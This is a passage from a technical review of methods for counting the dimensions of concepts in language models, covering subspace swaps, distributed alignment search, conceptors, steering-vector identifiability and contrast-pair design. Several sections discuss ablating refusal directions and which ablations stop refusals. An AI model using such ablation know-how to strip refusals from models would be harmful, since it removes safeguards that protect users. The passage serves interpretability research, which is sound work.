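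Removing random planes had almost no effect. Averaged over the last twelve layers of Llama-3-8B, removing a learned plane changed its own category's margin by 4.06 (the self-effect), against 0.013 for a random plane. The self-effect was 319 times the random effect in Llama-3-8B, 198 times in Gemma-2-9B and 147 times in Mistral-7B. This rules out a generic effect of removing two dimensions, but the learned planes were not very specific to their categories. In Llama-3-8B, the average collateral effect on other categories was 3.71, nearly as large as the self-effect. Weaker projections reduced both effects but were not much more selective.

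Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the planes were stable. They resampled the training requests, estimated each plane again and measured the overlap, which is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. Identical planes have an overlap of 1, while random planes have an overlap of about 0.0005. The table compares these results with the overlaps between different categories. In both cases, they first removed two directions associated with the decision to refuse.

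| Model | Same category, resampled data | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 0.667 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.402 | 0.266 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.331 | 0.332 |

Sharma and colleagues call the planes highly reproducible because the overlaps are hundreds of times above chance. But in Llama and Mistral, a category's plane matched its own re-estimate about as well as it matched the planes of other categories. This comparison is rough because the resampling results come from one layer and the others are averaged over twelve. For two planes, an overlap of 0.331 means the squared cosines add up to 0.66 out of a possible 2, less than one fully shared direction. These results are weak evidence for two stable, category-specific dimensions. The planes that Sharma and colleagues ablated still contained the decision directions, so those planes may have been more stable.

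### Swapping a task's subspace between prompts

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* used swaps to study how Llama-3-8B infers a task from examples in its prompt. The tasks covered 34 relations, such as naming a country's capital. A clean prompt had twelve correct examples of one relation, followed by a question. A corrupted prompt had the same format, but its examples showed no consistent relation.

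The researchers estimated the subspace from the covariance between the activations at the last token and the vectors the model uses to score the correct answers. With the 98% threshold, the subspace had 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. They then copied different parts of the activation at layer 30 from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how often the model answered correctly.

| Part copied from the clean run | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
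|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Complementary subspace | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The clean prompt gave 66.0%, so the 73 dimensions restored 20.5 points of the 26-point gap. In another test, the researchers inserted activations from one relation to make the model use that relation instead of the one in the prompt. This worked in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace of equal rank and 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task. Without any intervention, the model gave the other relation's answer 2.5% of the time. The unrelated-task result shows that a subspace estimated the same way for a different task doesn't work.

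The complement is sometimes useful, though. The researchers took the change that the examples caused in the activation and inserted parts of it into a run without examples. Inserting the part in the complement gave an accuracy of 39% with one example and 58% with twelve. Inserting the part in the concept subspace gave 51% and about 66%. The full model reached 75% with twelve examples. So some of what the model learns from a longer prompt lies outside the 73 dimensions.

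The result is good evidence that a small part of the activation can transmit most of the effect of the examples, but weaker evidence that the task itself takes about 70 dimensions. The researchers chose the rank with a variance threshold, and their main test didn't check whether 20 or 40 dimensions would restore as much. The subspace may also encode answers instead of the task, because it comes from directions that vary with the correct answers, the swap is near the end of a 32-layer model, and both prompts ask the same question. A stricter test would copy the subspace from a different question about the same relation. If the subspace encodes "name the capital", the model should give the capital for the question it was asked, but if it encodes the answer, the model should give the other question's capital.

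### Distributed alignment search

A researcher can also train directions so that swapping activations along them has the intended effect, instead of taking the directions from a spectrum. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced this method as distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher starts with a variable that the model might compute, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, the researcher works out what the model should answer to the base if the variable had its value from the source.

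DAS then swaps a k-dimensional subspace between the two runs, compares the answer with the expected one, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a new set of coordinates, with a block for each variable and another for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that give the expected answer.

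In its original experiments, the method found subspaces that perfectly matched two yes-or-no variables, one for whether two things were equal and one for whether one word implied another. Closer study showed that the subspace for word implication could be split into parts that represented the identities of the words. A perfect match therefore doesn't show that the model represents the variable as a single unit.

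In ordinary DAS, the researcher chooses k in advance and repeats the search for each value. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k during training. It gives each new coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and trains these weights together with the directions. This replaces the manual search, but the k it finds still depends on the training objective.

### The subspace patching illusion

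A swap can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output always equals the third value, x, because the first value has no effect on it and the second is always zero.

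Now consider a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two values. If the source input is x′, the hidden values become

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The swap works perfectly, although neither the first nor the second value normally carries x to the output. The first value supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second supplies the influence on the output.

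Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, by naming the person mentioned only once. They used DAS to look for a single direction carrying the order of the names, both in the residual stream and in the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the components that compute each layer's update. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer have no effect on the rest of the model.

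Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A score of 100% means no average preference for either name, and a higher score means the model prefers the wrong one. Swapping the whole MLP layer scored −8%, but swapping only the trained direction within it scored 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the output, the score fell to 13.5%. In the residual stream, swapping the whole activation scored 123.6%, and swapping the trained direction scored 140.7%. They consider the residual-stream direction a genuine success because further tests of the model's mechanism supported it.

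The MLP result shows that testing a single direction can mislead a dimension count. Swapping one direction in that layer had a substantial effect, even though swapping the layer's whole activation had almost none. If we tested only that direction, the order of the names would appear to have one dimension in the layer, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about distributed representations. They point out that the trained MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components that each remove half of the preference could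 together reverse it. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual knowledge, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

Their main technical objection concerns the test for an illusion, which removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output and checks whether the swap still works. In the three-value network, they applied this test to the direction that really carries x, (0, 0, 1), and found that only 20% of the effect remained. But the same calculation leaves 40% for the illusory direction. If the remaining part of each direction is rescaled to length one, as the swap formula of Makelov and colleagues requires, both directions keep 100% of their effect. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so the example doesn't settle the dispute about larger models.

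Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general way to judge such results. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives its sensitivity to each coordinate. To a first approximation, a swap along a unit direction d changes the output by

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of swapping the whole activation. The effect along one direction can therefore exceed the effect of the whole swap only if the effects along the others add up to a negative number. For example, suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). The whole swap has no effect, but a swap along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of ½ and one along (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −½.

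Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. With the usual training objective, which rewards making the source's answer more likely, swapping a single direction just before the output had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation on almost all tasks. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping a direction for the sentiment of film reviews had three times the effect of swapping the whole activation. These larger effects also appeared on held-out pairs. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to match the effect of swapping the whole input.

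Their theory also explains why a curve from DAS can level off at k = 1. If the output depends on the same direction for every pair, one trained dimension already has the largest effect that any larger subspace, except the full space, can produce. This result holds only to a first approximation, but the condition is realistic just before the output when the task has two fixed answers. The curve would then be flat from k = 1 even if the source and base activations differed along many dimensions.

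Swapping the whole activation is therefore a useful baseline for any dimension count. In the in-context-learning experiment, the 73 dimensions restored less than the whole activation did, and the researchers didn't train them to maximise the swap's effect. In GPT-2, swapping the trained MLP direction had a clearly larger effect than swapping the whole MLP activation.

### Conceptors as a graded alternative

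All these methods except Boundless DAS treat each direction as either inside the subspace or outside it. A conceptor instead gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) calls this a "soft projection". If R is the average of hhᵀ over a set of activations, the conceptor is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and a is a setting called the aperture. C has the same principal directions as R. If R has eigenvalue λⱼ along one of them, C multiplies an activation's component in that direction by

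γⱼ = λⱼ/(λⱼ + a⁻²)

A direction with λⱼ much larger than a⁻² passes through almost unchanged, and one with a much smaller λⱼ nearly disappears. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) contrasts this gradual transition with the hard cut-off of keeping only the first k principal components.

One can apply the same formula to difference vectors by replacing R with the matrix M from the uncentred decomposition. Using C in place of P then gives a partial ablation, h − Ch, or a partial swap, h_base + C(h_source − h_base). The sum of the weights is a graded count of dimensions. For the four difference vectors with eigenvalues 9, 0.5 and 0.5, this count depends on the aperture.

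| Aperture a | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.90, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.99, 0.82, 0.82 | 2.62 |

This avoids treating the tenth component as essential and the eleventh as irrelevant when their eigenvalues are almost equal. But the aperture, like k, has to be chosen, and its meaning depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten has the same effect on the weights as multiplying the aperture by ten. A conceptor also doesn't separate the concept from noise. With an aperture of 1, the 200 difference vectors of pure noise from the earlier example would count as about 190 dimensions.

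## Why several different directions can control the same behaviour

Researchers can often steer a model to the same behaviour with several quite different vectors. Counting these vectors can greatly overestimate the behaviour's dimensionality. Suppose a score for the behaviour, such as the log-odds of refusing, depends on the activation only through its position along one direction g of length one. Adding v then raises the score by g·v, so any vector with a positive component along g can produce the behaviour if researchers add enough of it.

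Suppose a behaviour depends only on the direction g = (½, ½, ½, ½) in a four-dimensional space. Each coordinate axis has a cosine of ½ with g, so steering along any axis at twice the strength has the same effect as steering along g. A researcher could therefore find four perpendicular directions that control the behaviour, even though it depends on only one. In any number of dimensions, the squared cosines of perpendicular directions with g add up to at most 1, so at most 11 of them can have a cosine of 0.3, but 100 can have a cosine of 0.1. The number found therefore depends on how strongly the researcher is willing to steer. If removing the component along g from each vector stopped them all from working, that would show that they all rely on g. The refusal directions in a reported cone may likewise all work through one direction, unless the researchers show that they act independently.

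### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can never single out one steering vector. Their argument concerns the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. For small steering strengths α, the logits o change approximately in proportion to the added vector:

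o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the sensitivity of each logit to each coordinate of the activation. Now suppose later layers ignore some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0. All such directions together form the null space of J. For any number β,

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

Each β gives a different vector with the same effect as v, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. If an activation holds d numbers and J has rank r, the null space of J has d − r dimensions, and no test on the outputs can determine the part of v inside it.

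The algebra is correct, but it applies only if the null space of J contains nonzero vectors. Vocabularies usually have many more tokens than activations have coordinates, so J could have rank d, which would leave only the zero vector in its null space. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and two vectors are equivalent only if the difference between them has no effect on later layers for any prompt. The shape of the GPT-2 MLP layer that Makelov and colleagues studied guarantees thousands of dimensions with no effect on later layers, but the residual stream has no such guarantee.

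Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how much activations varied over 200 prompts. They found appreciable variance along only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 of the 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But 200 prompts can produce variance along at most 200 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have looked inactive regardless of how the model represented the prompts.

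A direction along which activations never vary can still affect the output. In the three-value network from the patching dispute, the second value never varies but affects the output most, while the first varies but has no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly check that the two null spaces coincide.

### Whether the steered outputs were equivalent

Their experiments covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in both models. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 50 contrast pairs at the middle layer, then used classifiers to score the trait in steered outputs. They compared outputs using Cohen's d (the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation) and counted two vectors as equivalent if d was between -0.2 and 0.2.

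The first experiment added a random perpendicular vector of length one to v and steered on 100 new prompts. The effect size averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen over ten random vectors per trait. Chance alone would give about 0.11 with 100 independent outputs in each group, so these results are consistent with no difference. But the change to v may have been small. If v had length 10, the added vector would turn it by only about 6 degrees.

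Other results were less clear. With 50 random vectors per trait, three of the ten averages exceeded 0.2. In a test of different kinds of prompts, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to higher variance in the classifier scores, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance should make it smaller.

A small difference between two steered outputs also shows equivalence only if steering changed the output, since two vectors with no effect would pass the same test. This is a realistic concern because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which steering was much more effective for some concepts than others, and sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and they plot trait scores at strengths from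 0 to 3. But the effect sizes they report all compare one steered output with another, not with unsteered output.

Steering with v moved the next-token logits a distance of 44 to 113 from an unsteered baseline in Qwen and 88 to 206 in Llama. Adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length then moved them again, by 85% to 105% of the first distance in Qwen and 54% to 84% in Llama. If later layers were unaffected by the added vector, the second distance would have been close to zero, so the null space can't explain why these random vectors didn't change the trait scores.

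Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the perpendicular vector to v moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector. But replacing v both removes its effect and adds a new one. If these effects are perpendicular and have sizes a and b, replacement moves the logits by √(a² + b²). For formality in Qwen, a = 43.7 and b = 40.9, which gives 59.9, and the measured distance was 57.8. The formula comes within 15% of the measured distance in all ten cases, so the perpendicular vectors seem to have acted like any other random vectors.

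A better explanation is that a trait score is a single number, and a random change to thousands of logits usually has little effect on it. Venkatesh and Kurapath explain it similarly, comparing the random changes to turbulence in a steady wind. This explanation supports a weaker claim than their proof does, namely that many vectors have the same effect on one trait but not on the model's output as a whole.

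Two vectors that have the same effect on one trait may have different side effects, and the angle between vectors predicts those side effects poorly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), the cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected another, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23%. The cosine predicts poorly partly because it is the same in both directions, while steering behaviour A can affect B differently from how steering B affects A.

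### The near-opposite pair

The second experiment compared two ways of finding a vector, the difference in means and the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, and the largest effect size between their steered outputs was 0.25. The hardest result to explain is sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54 and the effect size was 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe these two vectors as nearly opposite, although the angle between them is about 123 degrees.

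Two such vectors of the same length can raise the sentiment score equally, in proportion to their strength, only if each has at most 48% of the effect of the best vector of that length. Such a weak effect would be surprising for the difference in means, which comes from prompts asking for enthusiastic and negative reviews.

It is also possible that neither vector changed sentiment much. In the logit test, the difference in means changed Llama's next-token scores, but those changes may not have made its text more positive. PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, so the second vector could just as well have pointed the other way. Steering with its negative would help test this, because the negative should lower sentiment if the vector raises it. If the vector and its negative both have the same measured effect as the difference in means, the test probably isn't detecting any steering.

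### Three sources of multiple working directions

Small examples with an activation (a, b) show how several directions can work for different reasons.

Two steering vectors can have the same effect if they differ only along a direction that later layers don't use. Suppose activations have coordinates (a, b), the behaviour occurs when a is positive, and b has no effect on later layers. Adding (1, 5) or (1, −5) then has the same effect as adding (1, 0), although the first two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.92. The behaviour depends on only one dimension. To check for this in a model, one can add the difference between two working vectors, here (0, 10), to an unsteered run. If later layers don't use that direction, the output won't change.

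Several directions can control the same behaviour when the activations contain redundant copies of a concept. Suppose coordinates a and b each carry a copy, and the behaviour occurs when either is positive. The activation is (−1, −1) without the concept and (3, 1) or (1, 3) with it, because the strength of each copy varies. Adding (2, 0) or (0, 2) to (−1, −1) makes one coordinate positive, which produces the behaviour. Ablating a from the activations with the concept leaves (0, 1) or (0, 3), so b still produces the behaviour. Ablating the shared direction (1, 1) leaves (1, −1) or (−1, 1), where one coordinate is still positive. Suppressing the behaviour by ablation therefore takes two dimensions, even though one is enough to induce it. If the copies always had equal strength, as in (2, 2), ablating (1, 1) would remove both.

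**Different concepts can affect the same decision.** Suppose a is 1 when a request is dangerous, b is 1 when it asks for private data, and each is otherwise 0. The model refuses when a + b exceeds ½, so steering along either coordinate causes refusals. As in the invented model with two contexts, ablating one coordinate stops only one kind of refusal, while ablating (1, 1) stops both. Representing the reasons for refusing takes two dimensions, but the decision depends only on a + b. A later layer might store only this sum, in which case a researcher would find one dimension in that layer and two in this one.

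Real models may combine all three. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared refusal vectors found by different methods at the same layer. The vectors were only modestly similar, but they acted through largely the same components in later layers. The vectors may feed into a shared decision, or they may share one useful direction and differ mainly in directions that matter little for refusal. Removing the shared direction from the vectors and testing whether they still work could distinguish these explanations.

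### Circles and other curved shapes

Counting directions can also mislead when a concept's activations lie on a curve. If a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, day k is at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The angle alone specifies the day, so the circle has one intrinsic dimension. But no straight line contains it, so it spans two linear dimensions. Other curves can span many more linear dimensions and still have an intrinsic dimension of one.

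Contrast pairs that compare each day of the week with the next give seven difference vectors, each in a different direction. The step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday, although both mean "one day later". The seven steps add up to zero, so the difference in means is zero, but the contrast matrix has two equal singular values. Moving every day forward by one takes a rotation, so no fixed steering vector can do it.

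*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* tested whether models use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers found a plane in which the days formed a circle, moved the activation to another day's position in that plane, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the results implied that the angle encodes the day. The activation for "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and the one for "very late on Monday" shifted towards Tuesday, so the circle seems to represent time continuously.

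Two dimensions may still be too few for the whole feature. In the circles found with sparse autoencoders, the first principal component was usually an overall intensity that set the circle's radius. That makes the shape closer to a cone, which spans three dimensions. Finding a circle also doesn't prove that the model can use it. GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

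A model can represent a concept in some dimensions and calculate with it in others. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle but doesn't count around it. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It adds using features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suit base-10 arithmetic, rather than every 12. On whole numbers, a pattern with period 2 needs one linear dimension and patterns with periods 5 and 10 need two each, so these three alone could span five. Two dimensions may therefore be enough to represent the month in the question but too few for the addition.

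Behaviours may also be represented by curved shapes. *Curveball Steering* (2026) examined eight concepts in Llama-3.2-1B and found that the local steering direction varied across the activation space. The directions formed clearer clusters for behaviours such as corrigibility and power-seeking than for linguistic traits such as humour. Researchers who pool pairs from different parts of a curved shape may count its changing direction as separate dimensions.

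### Concepts with many values

A concept such as animals has many possible values, so a good representation should cover mammals, birds and insects without including vehicles. One candidate is an affine subspace, which is a flat subspace that need not pass through zero:

{b + Lq}

The offset b locates the centre of the affine subspace, the k columns of L are its directions, and q gives a position along them. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to compare affine subspaces with single directions, curves and other shapes. They tested ten methods on four models, using animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years as concepts.

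The benchmark, MAxBench, draws random points from whatever shape a method finds and uses them for steering. For a sampled point p, it replaces the activation h with

(1 − α)h + αp

and lets the model answer an ordinary instruction. A language model then scores the output from 0 to 2 on each of AxBench's three criteria (concept, fluency and instruction-following). A fourth score measures diversity, using entropy to check how evenly the outputs cover different instances and categories of the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of all four, so a method does badly if it always produces dogs, even if it writes about them fluently. The related paper *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* frames the same two aims as precision and recall.

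The table gives some of the average scores for Gemma-3-1B.

| Method | Concept | Diversity | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| One direction through zero, from the difference in means | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Random points in all directions around the concept's centre | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Affine subspace from differences between class means | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.59 |

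The affine subspace beat the single direction by a wide margin, mainly because it was centred on the concept's average activation, while the single direction passed through zero. Its extra dimensions mattered less. When Appapogu and colleagues moved the affine methods' subspaces to zero, the methods' scores fell. Even random points around the correct centre did much better than the single direction in this model. They did substantially worse in the other three models, so the choice of directions matters too.

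The scores changed little as the number of dimensions rose from 1 to 16, with slight improvements for some concepts. MAxBench is therefore better evidence for including an offset than for any particular number of dimensions. It also used only one layer per model and five test instructions, and a different way of sampling points could favour a different number of dimensions.

Even for days of the week, a curve did not consistently beat a flat subspace. Appapogu and colleagues fitted a closed curve through the average activations of the seven days. The curve scored higher than the best affine subspace in Gemma-3-27B (1.93 against 1.84) and slightly higher in Qwen-3.5-4B (1.73 against 1.72), but lower in Llama-3.1-8B (1.71 against 1.81). Asking for a day in the prompt scored between 1.80 and 1.87 in these three models, so neither the curve nor the affine subspace reliably beat prompting.

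### Gaussian concept subspaces

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) represent a concept as a probability distribution over vectors. For each of 16 concepts, such as birds or towns, they generated 5,000 descriptions that matched the concept and 5,000 that didn't. They trained 1,000 linear probes, each on 1,000 matching and 1,000 non-matching descriptions drawn at random with replacement. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to the probes' weight vectors, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and called this a Gaussian concept subspace.

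The spread of this distribution doesn't give the concept's dimension. Each coordinate has its own variance, so the distribution normally extends into all d dimensions, even for a concept with one true direction. Probes for such a concept would still differ because they were trained on different samples. The cosines between the probes' weight vectors were about 0.8 to 0.9, so the estimated direction is fairly stable but not exact.

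The steering results don't show a need for several dimensions either. Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B towards joyful film reviews with a single vector, the average of vectors sampled near the centre of the distribution. Its best joyfulness score was 2.98, almost the same as the 3.02 from one probe trained on all the data. The averaged vector produced less repetitive and less chaotic text at its best setting, which may make it more useful in practice.

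The 1,000 probes could still help estimate the concept's dimension. If they varied around their mean mostly in a few directions, one could remove the mean direction and test whether those few can be used to read or steer the concept. But the fitted Gaussian treats the coordinates as independent, so it discards the correlations between them that are needed to find such directions.

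## How contrast pairs, layer and token position change the estimate

Changing the contrast pairs, the layer or the token position can change the dimension count even when the model, concept and method stay the same. The pairs matter because a spectral estimate counts every direction in which the difference vectors vary, including directions unrelated to the concept.

### What each pair design adds

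Suppose a concept shifts activations by 3 along one axis, and a difference in text length shifts them by 2 along a perpendicular axis. If the text with the concept is always longer, every difference vector is (3, 2). The contrast matrix then has a single component, but it points 34 degrees away from the concept. If the text with the concept is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the rest, the difference vectors are (3, 2) and (3, −2). Their mean, (3, 0), points along the concept, but the uncentred eigenvalues are 9 and 4, so the component count rises to two. Because balancing an unwanted difference across pairs inflates the count in this way, the two texts in each pair need equal lengths to avoid both errors.

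Most studies use one of four designs.

| Design | What the two members share | What else can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed instructions on one question | the question | the wording of the instructions, and the fact of having received them |
| Opposed responses to one question | the question | the length, style and wording of the responses |
| Minimal word edits | nearly every word | the edited word itself, and anything that changes with it |
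| Unmatched groups of prompts | nothing in particular | topic, wording, length and format |

When contrast pairs use opposed instructions, the difference between the instructions can dominate every pair. Sharma and colleagues told models to refuse or comply with requests in five categories, and the subspaces for the categories overlapped heavily. The overlap became lower and more varied after they removed two directions associated with the decision to refuse, which had made the categories look more alike than they were. The design also can't separate a model's decision to refuse from its representation of having been told to refuse.

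Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, reduced this problem by deleting the instructions before recording activations. They had each model answer a question under two opposite system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), then recorded activations on the question and response alone. The instruction could then affect the difference vectors only through the text of the response. But the two responses can still differ in style and length. For example, a refusal is often much shorter than a helpful answer.

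Multiple-choice questions keep the responses short, usually to one letter, but the letter becomes a nuisance variable. If the answer that shows the behaviour is always A, the mean difference includes the difference between A and B. If it is A half the time, the letter's effect cancels in the mean difference but adds a component to the spectrum, as length did.

*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes minimal edits, which change a text as little as possible, for studying how a single property, such as a respectful tone, affects readers. An edit may also change correlated properties, so Sood assumes that these incidental changes average out over many pairs. That is reasonable for the mean difference, but the incidental changes remain in the spectrum even when they cancel in the mean.

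Unmatched groups of prompts provide the least control over differences unrelated to the concept. If a researcher pairs harmful and harmless prompts at random and both groups cover the same five topics, the topic differences alone can span four dimensions. If the groups cover different topics, the direction of the mean difference also partly reflects topic, as it did when Xenos and colleagues deliberately skewed the topics in their data. The choice of design can change the estimate even when the concept's name stays the same. Wang and colleagues found different steering dimensionalities for refusal with unmatched prompts and with opposed responses.

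### Templates that are too similar or too varied

Near-identical pairs can make a multidimensional concept look one-dimensional. Suppose a model represents lying along one axis and misleading by omission along another. If a researcher builds 200 pairs from a single template about false statements, only the first axis varies, so the spectrum has one component. Split-half tests will give the same result, because both halves use the same template. If every pair also swaps the same two words, the component may represent those words more than the concept.

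The design of the prompts can change the estimated direction of a concept. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for 36 behaviours from seven prompt designs. The designs used different combinations of an instruction, five worked examples and an answer already filled in. The vectors steered Llama-2-7B-Chat about equally well on average, and no design was clearly best. But the cosine similarities between vectors built from the same questions under different designs ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

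Pooling such designs could easily produce several components. If seven vectors of equal length all have a cosine of 0.4 with one another, their participation ratio is about 3.6. But the vectors might all affect the behaviour through one shared direction, so this ratio wouldn't show that the behaviour has three or four dimensions.

A similar problem can arise within one design. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* studied 20 concepts, such as humour and hedging, in three models. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of opposed instructions, and combining these with 100 questions gave 500 difference vectors. For hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, two of the five pairs gave directions that disagreed with the other three in most layers. In Gemma 3 27B, a different two pairs disagreed with the rest. A spectrum of all 500 vectors could show such a split as an extra dimension of hallucination,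 although it comes from the wording of the instructions.

Dropping the outlying pairs raised the steering score by 3.2 points out of 100 in the smaller model but lowered it by 1.3 at matched settings in the larger one. So outlying pairs can contain useful information, and disagreement with the other pairs isn't by itself a good reason to discard one.

A few unusually long difference vectors can also dominate the average. This happened for a "golden gate" concept in Gemma 3 27B, where a small set of vectors were about ten times as long as the rest. Scaling every vector to length one before averaging improved the steering score by 6.5 points.

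### How many pairs are enough

Estimating a mean difference takes fairly few pairs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) compared steering vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs, using the same 36 behaviours. For most behaviours, cosine similarity with the 500-pair vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Behaviours that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs.

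These cosines overstate the agreement between independent samples, because the small samples were part of the 500 pairs. If n of N pairs are drawn at random, and s is the average squared distance of the difference vectors from their mean divided by the squared length of the mean, then the cosine is approximately

√((1 + s/N) / (1 + s/n))

A cosine of 0.95 with n = 150 and N = 500 implies that s is about 24. The mean differences from two separate samples of 150 pairs would then have a cosine of only about 0.86. At this value of s, the mean difference accounts for only about 4% of the average squared length of the difference vectors. A behaviour can therefore have a stable mean difference and still need many dimensions to reach a 90% variance threshold.

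The variety of the pairs can matter more than their number. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* averaged activations over the response and used analysis of variance to divide the scatter of the difference vectors around their mean. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the scatter, the instruction pair for 16%, and the combination of the two for 42%. The paper concludes that the choice of instructions matters little, partly because reweighting the five instruction pairs barely changed the steering vector.

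But there were only five instruction pairs, so their effects averaged out little. If we treat the instructions and questions as random samples from larger sets, the reported shares imply that the instructions cause about 90% of the sampling error in the mean difference. A sixth instruction pair would reduce this error more than another 100 questions would. Reweighting the same five pairs doesn't show how the result would change with five new ones.

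The large share for questions could mean that the concept takes a different form in different contexts, which is the paper's interpretation. To test this, the researchers steered with the direction along which the question averages varied most, using eight concepts. The steering score fell by 18.8 points on average, so this direction by itself did not induce the concepts. However, the test doesn't rule out a second dimension, because the researchers added the same vector every time. Questions lie on both sides of their average, so a direction that helps when added for some questions should be subtracted for others.

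### What agreement between difference vectors says about dimension

The average cosine between pairs of difference vectors gives a quick check on the estimated dimensionality. If there are many vectors, all scaled to length one, the squared length of their mean is close to this average, and the first uncentred component accounts for at least that share of their total squared length. An average cosine of 0.8 therefore implies a first component of at least 80% and a participation ratio of at most 1/0.8², or about 1.6. These bounds are very loose when the average cosine is as low as 0.1.

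Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects on behaviours with higher agreement and moved fewer of their test questions in the wrong direction. Across all behaviours, steering moved about a third of the questions the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours.

Agreement may be low because the model doesn't represent the behaviour along one direction, or because the pairs don't isolate the behaviour. Braun favours the first explanation, arguing that a fixed vector is too simple to match representations that are often non-linear. The success of steering was correlated across the seven prompt designs, so the prompt format is probably not the main cause. But all seven designs used the same questions, and ambiguous questions would affect every design. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that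 how well a behaviour could be steered depended mostly on the dataset rather than the model, and that spurious biases could contribute substantially to the effect of steering. Both findings are compatible with faults in the questions.

### Layer

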